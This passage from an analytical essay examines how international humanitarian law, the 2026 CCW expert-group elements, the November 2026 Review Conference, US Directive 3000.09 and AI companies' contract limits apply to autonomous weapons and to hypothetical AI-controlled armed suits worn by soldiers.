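The rules on booby-traps may cover that case better. Customary law prohibits booby-traps attached to people entitled to special protection, and the treaty on such devices expressly mentions the wounded. It defines a booby-trap as a device that kills or injures unexpectedly when someone approaches an apparently harmless object or does something apparently safe. A suit that shoots whoever comes near its unconscious wearer fits that definition closely, and the definition requires no intent to betray. Applying the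 definition to a suit is still an argument by analogy, because the drafters were thinking of hidden explosives.

Legal or not, such suits would endanger wounded soldiers who had never worn one. Lubell and Al-Khateeb fear that if brain implants become common, soldiers may assume that every fallen enemy has an active one and stop sparing the wounded. Armed suits would give them a stronger reason. If a share *p* of fallen soldiers can still shoot, someone who approaches *n* of them will meet at least one with a probability of

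1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With the invented figures of one armed casualty in 50 and 35 approaches, this is

1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51.

A soldier who held his fire and approached 35 fallen enemies would have about an even chance of meeting at least one whose body could still fire a gun. The law would still forbid him to shoot the wounded as a precaution, because a general fear of fallen enemies does not justify an attack on a particular one. But armies would find this rule much harder to enforce once their soldiers had seen a comrade killed by a body that looked lifeless.

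Lubell and Al-Khateeb suggest that a soldier with an implant could surrender credibly by declaring it, showing that she could no longer use it as a weapon, and giving the enemy some way to verify this, such as checking that it was not transmitting. They expect verification to be the hardest step because armies will not want to reveal how their devices work. They add that captors who do not understand a device may be unable to give proper medical care, and might have to ask the other side for information through the ICRC.

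An unconscious soldier cannot take any of these steps, so the suit would have to take them for her. When she lost consciousness, it could disarm itself, point the gun at the ground and show a light that both sides knew. Her army could publish instructions for removing the suit without revealing anything about its software. The signal would be useful only if nobody fired after showing it, and a single suit that did so, through a fault or deceit, could destroy the enemy's trust in all of them. A suit would not need the signal to show that it was disarmed if the enemy could see from a distance that it had no gun and no mount for one.

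## What governments have agreed about human control

The 1977 Protocol was not written with machine-controlled soldiers in mind, so lawyers have to apply much of it to them by analogy. Governments have been discussing new rules for autonomous weapons since 2014. By late 2026 they had agreed on what counts as an autonomous weapon and on the need for human judgement, but not on whether new rules should be legally binding.

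### A treaty that works by consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Separate protocols set the limits on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Supporters of new rules want to add a protocol on autonomous weapons.

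The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quotes one of its officials accusing some states of "weaponizing" this rule to prevent progress. But the rule also gives the major military powers a reason to take part, and a treaty without them would leave out many of the states most likely to build autonomous weapons.

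Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, writes in *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the talks began as informal meetings and became a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2017. In 2023 the CCW's members told the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature. Delegates could therefore discuss what a treaty might contain without first agreeing that there should be one. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group, which met for 30 days over three years and worked from a draft known as the rolling text.

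### The elements adopted in September 2026

The group's official adoption date is 4 September 2026, although the talks continued into the early hours of the next day. In den Bosch had proposed that they "stop the clock", according to a United Nations transcript.

In the December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the elements begin by describing a lethal autonomous weapon system as "weapons and technological components" that work together as a unit. The unit must be able to identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening during those tasks. A system can fit this description even if a person set the parameters of its targets beforehand, or if it only damages objects.

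Shortly before the group adopted the final version, in den Bosch put on record the group's understanding that the revised description applies to systems based on what they can do, regardless of what their designers built them for. The group had considered definitions based on a system's purpose but had not adopted them.

He also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people behind the attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. A weapon sent against that formation would apparently not count as autonomous, but a weapon does count if people choose only a category, such as tanks, and the system selects which tanks to attack.

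A recent attack shows how hard this line can be to draw. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) describes a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026. According to a *New York Times* investigation, operators directed the drone to the station and its AI then selected a target there, apparently some propane tanks. By in den Bosch's explanation, the drone was probably an autonomous weapon, because people chose the place but left the choice of object to software. Its operators could reply that they had chosen the whole station as their target.

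The December draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot comply with IHL for some other reason. It would also prohibit using a weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. Most of these prohibitions restate existing law, which already bars armies from using weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Armies could use other autonomous weapons under certain conditions. The French delegate said the adopted report kept this division between prohibition and regulation, according to a transcript of the preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

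Several provisions were dropped during the last two days, including a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring unlawful autonomous weapons. Writing in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. He therefore removed the paragraph.

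According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others then insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or the properties that engineers would have to test, namely whether systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. In den Bosch said the text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

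Another change narrowed the scope from all international law to international humanitarian law (IHL). This may make little difference during a war to the people being targeted. But soldiers are protected against degrading treatment and interference with their bodies mainly by human rights law, which the narrower scope excludes.

### What the elements require of people

The December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. A person in a responsible chain of command would have to assess the legal obligations. States should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself. They should also ensure that it cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention, and that either someone can deactivate it in time or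 it can deactivate itself.

The term "context-appropriate" allows a gun on a ship in an empty sea to have less supervision than a gun in a village. It also doesn't specify when people must exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that Robert in den Bosch asked delegates whether the term meant that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before a system selected its target. Italy's delegate later described the adopted elements as recognising human judgement and control "exercised directly or indirectly". A commander's decision in the morning might therefore count as sufficient control over an attack that afternoon.

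Human Rights Watch had urged states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In their statements on the elements, the United States and Türkiye instead referred to "control and human judgment". A government could use that word order to argue that software may exercise control as long as a person has exercised judgment. Human Rights Watch interprets the final report as affirming that judgment and control must both be human.

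Türkiye put on record a narrower interpretation, that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control over a weapon. It added that the paragraph on human control does not rule out autonomous functions within a mission that a person has already authorised, including for self-protection.

Other governments thought the elements left out too much. Panama said they lacked practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. France wanted more work on weapons that change their own mission and on legal reviews of modified systems. The states had agreed that people must be involved, but not on what an officer would have to do.

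### The Review Conference of November 2026

The elements are not binding, so the next step was for the CCW's Review Conference, held every five years, to decide. Before the experts' last session, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the elements. By the end of that session there were 70, or about 55% of the membership. That would have been enough for a majority vote, but not for consensus.

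Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, but the proposal failed. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported establishing binding rules fairly quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Yeni Şafak reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead. According to Anews, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The result could be a treaty or a political declaration, but the consensus rule still applies, so states could also fail to agree on anything.

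Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating one.

Supporters have more power in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In October 2026, 163 states in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The resolution does not oblige any country to limit its weapons, but it shows that supporters could try to negotiate outside the CCW if talks there remained blocked. States took this route to ban anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in the 2000s, but the United States, Russia and China did not join either treaty.

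Opponents may keep taking part in the Geneva talks partly because a treaty could be negotiated elsewhere. Opinio Juris' *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (2026) suggested before the final session that Israel, Russia and the United States might share the supporters' interest in agreeing on the elements. Russia can block any result of the Geneva talks, and it told the other CCW members in September that discussing the issue in another forum would be counterproductive.

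### Reasons for and against a treaty

Supporters of a treaty say that waiting will make limits harder to achieve, because armies will have built their forces around the weapons. Austria also wants to avoid differing national interpretations that could undermine international law. ThePrint reports that in den Bosch described another argument, that new rules must close gaps in accountability.

The ICRC wants a treaty to go beyond the elements. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded, sick or surrendering combatants. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire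 them.

The ICRC's second proposal would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A civilian bus can become a military objective while it carries troops, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon detects it. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object. Earlier drafts included this limit, but the July 2026 draft did not.

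Russia sees no convincing case for additional prohibitions. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. It also says autonomous weapons have advantages that could reduce harm, much as Arkin argued about robots that feel no fear. Those advantages could be a reason to allow accurate weapons, but they do not show that limiting where and for how long the weapons operate would do more harm than good.

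The United States also opposes a new treaty and argues that existing law is sufficient. According to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, it prefers national guidelines and sought flexibility in the text on exercising human judgement. At the September preparations, its delegate asked for more time to work out how IHL applies to these weapons and when armies should review modified ones. The delegate also suggested that states share information about their own practice, which could build trust even without a treaty.

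Türkiye went further and said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I and did not want a non-binding text to imply that it had accepted the Protocol's rules. It also wanted to protect its defence industry's research, source code and training data.

The opponents' claim that existing law is sufficient is strongest for the prohibitions, most of which are already part of IHL. It is weaker for supervision, because IHL does not specify how many hours an autonomous weapon may operate or whether someone must be able to switch it off. Two careful armies could reach very different answers, so a treaty that set such limits would add to current law.

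### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The United States has its own policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Contract language that OpenAI published in early 2026 still cited the 2023 version.

The directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It does not require a person to approve each target or to control the weapon by hand. Commanders can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, provided that they understand it and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The appropriate level of judgment can vary with the weapon and the situation.

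In practice, the directive limits autonomous weapons mainly by requiring testing and approval. Developers must show that a weapon works as intended in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces use them. Some defensive systems that attack only objects, such as incoming missiles, are exempt from this approval. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive it for urgent military need.

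The French position sounds stricter, but the two countries' policies may differ less in practice, since both depend on what commanders consider appropriate. Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* reports that France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits "partially autonomous" ones under a commander's "appropriate control". A French admiral explained that this control varies with the system and the situation.

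An armed suit that fired at people while its wearer was unconscious would need approval from senior Pentagon officials, because the exemption for defensive systems covers only those that fire at objects. The reviewers would have to decide whether switching on the armed setting that morning counted as appropriate judgement by a commander, and the directive does not forbid them to decide that it did.

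### Limits set by AI companies

Companies that sell AI can restrict its use through their contracts. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough to run such weapons, but he did not reject them on principle.

The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses of Anthropic's software and objected to a supplier limiting military operations. It declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. The Pentagon was reasonably concerned about depending on a company that could withdraw its software during a war. But punishing a supplier for setting such limits also discourages other companies from setting them.

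OpenAI then reached an agreement with the Pentagon and said its technology would not direct autonomous weapons. The contract language it published was narrower, ruling out independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement but not a person's approval of each shot, so the clause may prevent less than the company's summary suggests. The Pentagon can also change its policy.

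Neither company's limit on autonomous weapons clearly covers soldiers under AI command. If a squad followed a language model's orders about whom to shoot, people would still carry out every attack, and the Pentagon could argue that no autonomous weapon was involved.

### Whether the rules cover a controlled soldier

The December draft's description of an autonomous weapon can be tested on the soldier lying 300 metres from cover and on a conscious soldier in her squad.

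| Case | Who chooses the target | Who fires | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suit walks the unconscious soldier to cover | Nobody | Nobody | No |
| The suit fires its own gun while she is unconscious | Software | Software | Yes |
| The suit uses electrodes to close her finger on a trigger | Software | Software, through her hand | Probably |
| An officer must approve each shot from the suit | The officer, on the software's advice | Software | No, unless the suit can also fire without him |
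| A conscious soldier shoots the person an AI tells her to shoot | Software | The soldier | No |

The suit with its own gun is the simplest armed case. The gun is a weapon, and the cameras, computer and motors are technological components that work with it. Together they can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. The draft still covers the suit even though the commander chose its setting that morning, because it includes systems whose target parameters a person has set.

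Under In den Bosch's explanation, the suit's capability determines whether it fits the description. A suit with an armed setting would therefore fit even if the army called it a rescue device and bought it mainly to save casualties. A suit without a gun or targeting software would not fit until someone added them. France's concern about reviewing modified systems is important because a refit could turn medical equipment into an autonomous weapon.

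The electrodes create a more awkward problem, because a government could argue that a human being pulled the trigger, since the soldier's arm is neither a weapon nor a technological component. The better answer is that an operator has to make some decision, and an unconscious person makes none. The rifle, sensors, software and electrodes perform all three tasks, and her hand only transmits the movement. The new instrument could settle this by stating that a person is not an operator if the system moves her body without her deciding to move.

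The rules might not prohibit the suit even if they cover it. Its users would have to anticipate and limit its effects, which is difficult when nobody knows where the soldier will fall. They could meet the draft's requirement for deactivation by making the suit disarm itself if it loses its radio link. An army that wanted to keep the armed setting could use Türkiye's interpretation to describe the shots as self-protection that a commander had already authorised. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would prohibit the setting much more clearly.

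If an officer approves each shot, the suit may fall outside the rules because a human operator has intervened. A designer could avoid the rules by adding an approval button, even if the officer had only four seconds to press it. This loophole is narrower if the test is what the suit is capable of, as In den Bosch emphasizes, because the rules would still cover a suit that could also fire without approval. But they would not cover a suit that always needed approval to fire, however little the officer understood about each shot.

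The conscious soldier under AI orders is the case most clearly outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. The AI identifies and selects the target, but the soldier engages it. If the same AI sent the same coordinates to a robotic gun that fired without anyone's approval, the gun and the software would together be an autonomous weapon. The person in the doorway would face the same software mistake in both cases, and the soldier's judgement would be the only additional protection in the first.

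Treating the soldier as a component would make her fit the description, but it would be a bad solution because it would deny that she can refuse and might weaken her responsibility for an unlawful shot. A separate rule could instead require armies to give soldiers the evidence behind an AI's order, time to consider the order and the right to question it.

The Geneva talks are not meant to produce such a rule. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that their scope was "very narrow" because they leave out software that generates targets for people to attack. He cited the war against Iran, in which he said the Americans engaged up to 1,000 targets a day. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at a French institute, asked what supervision would ensure that an operator exercised judgement instead of providing "a rubber stamp".

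A political declaration that the United States launched in 2023 comes closer, because it covers military AI in general. The states that endorse it agree to train personnel to understand the limits of these systems and to reduce the risk of automation bias. But it is voluntary, and it gives soldiers no right to see why an AI has chosen a target.

The Geneva elements also do not protect the soldier from her own army. If the central AI walked her into the open to draw fire while she was awake and resisting, no autonomous weapon would be involved unless her suit was armed. If the suit closed her finger on a trigger after she had refused to shoot, the rules would probably cover the weapon, but they would address the danger to its target, not the violation of her will. She would have to rely on human rights law, which the final elements leave out, and on her country's military law.
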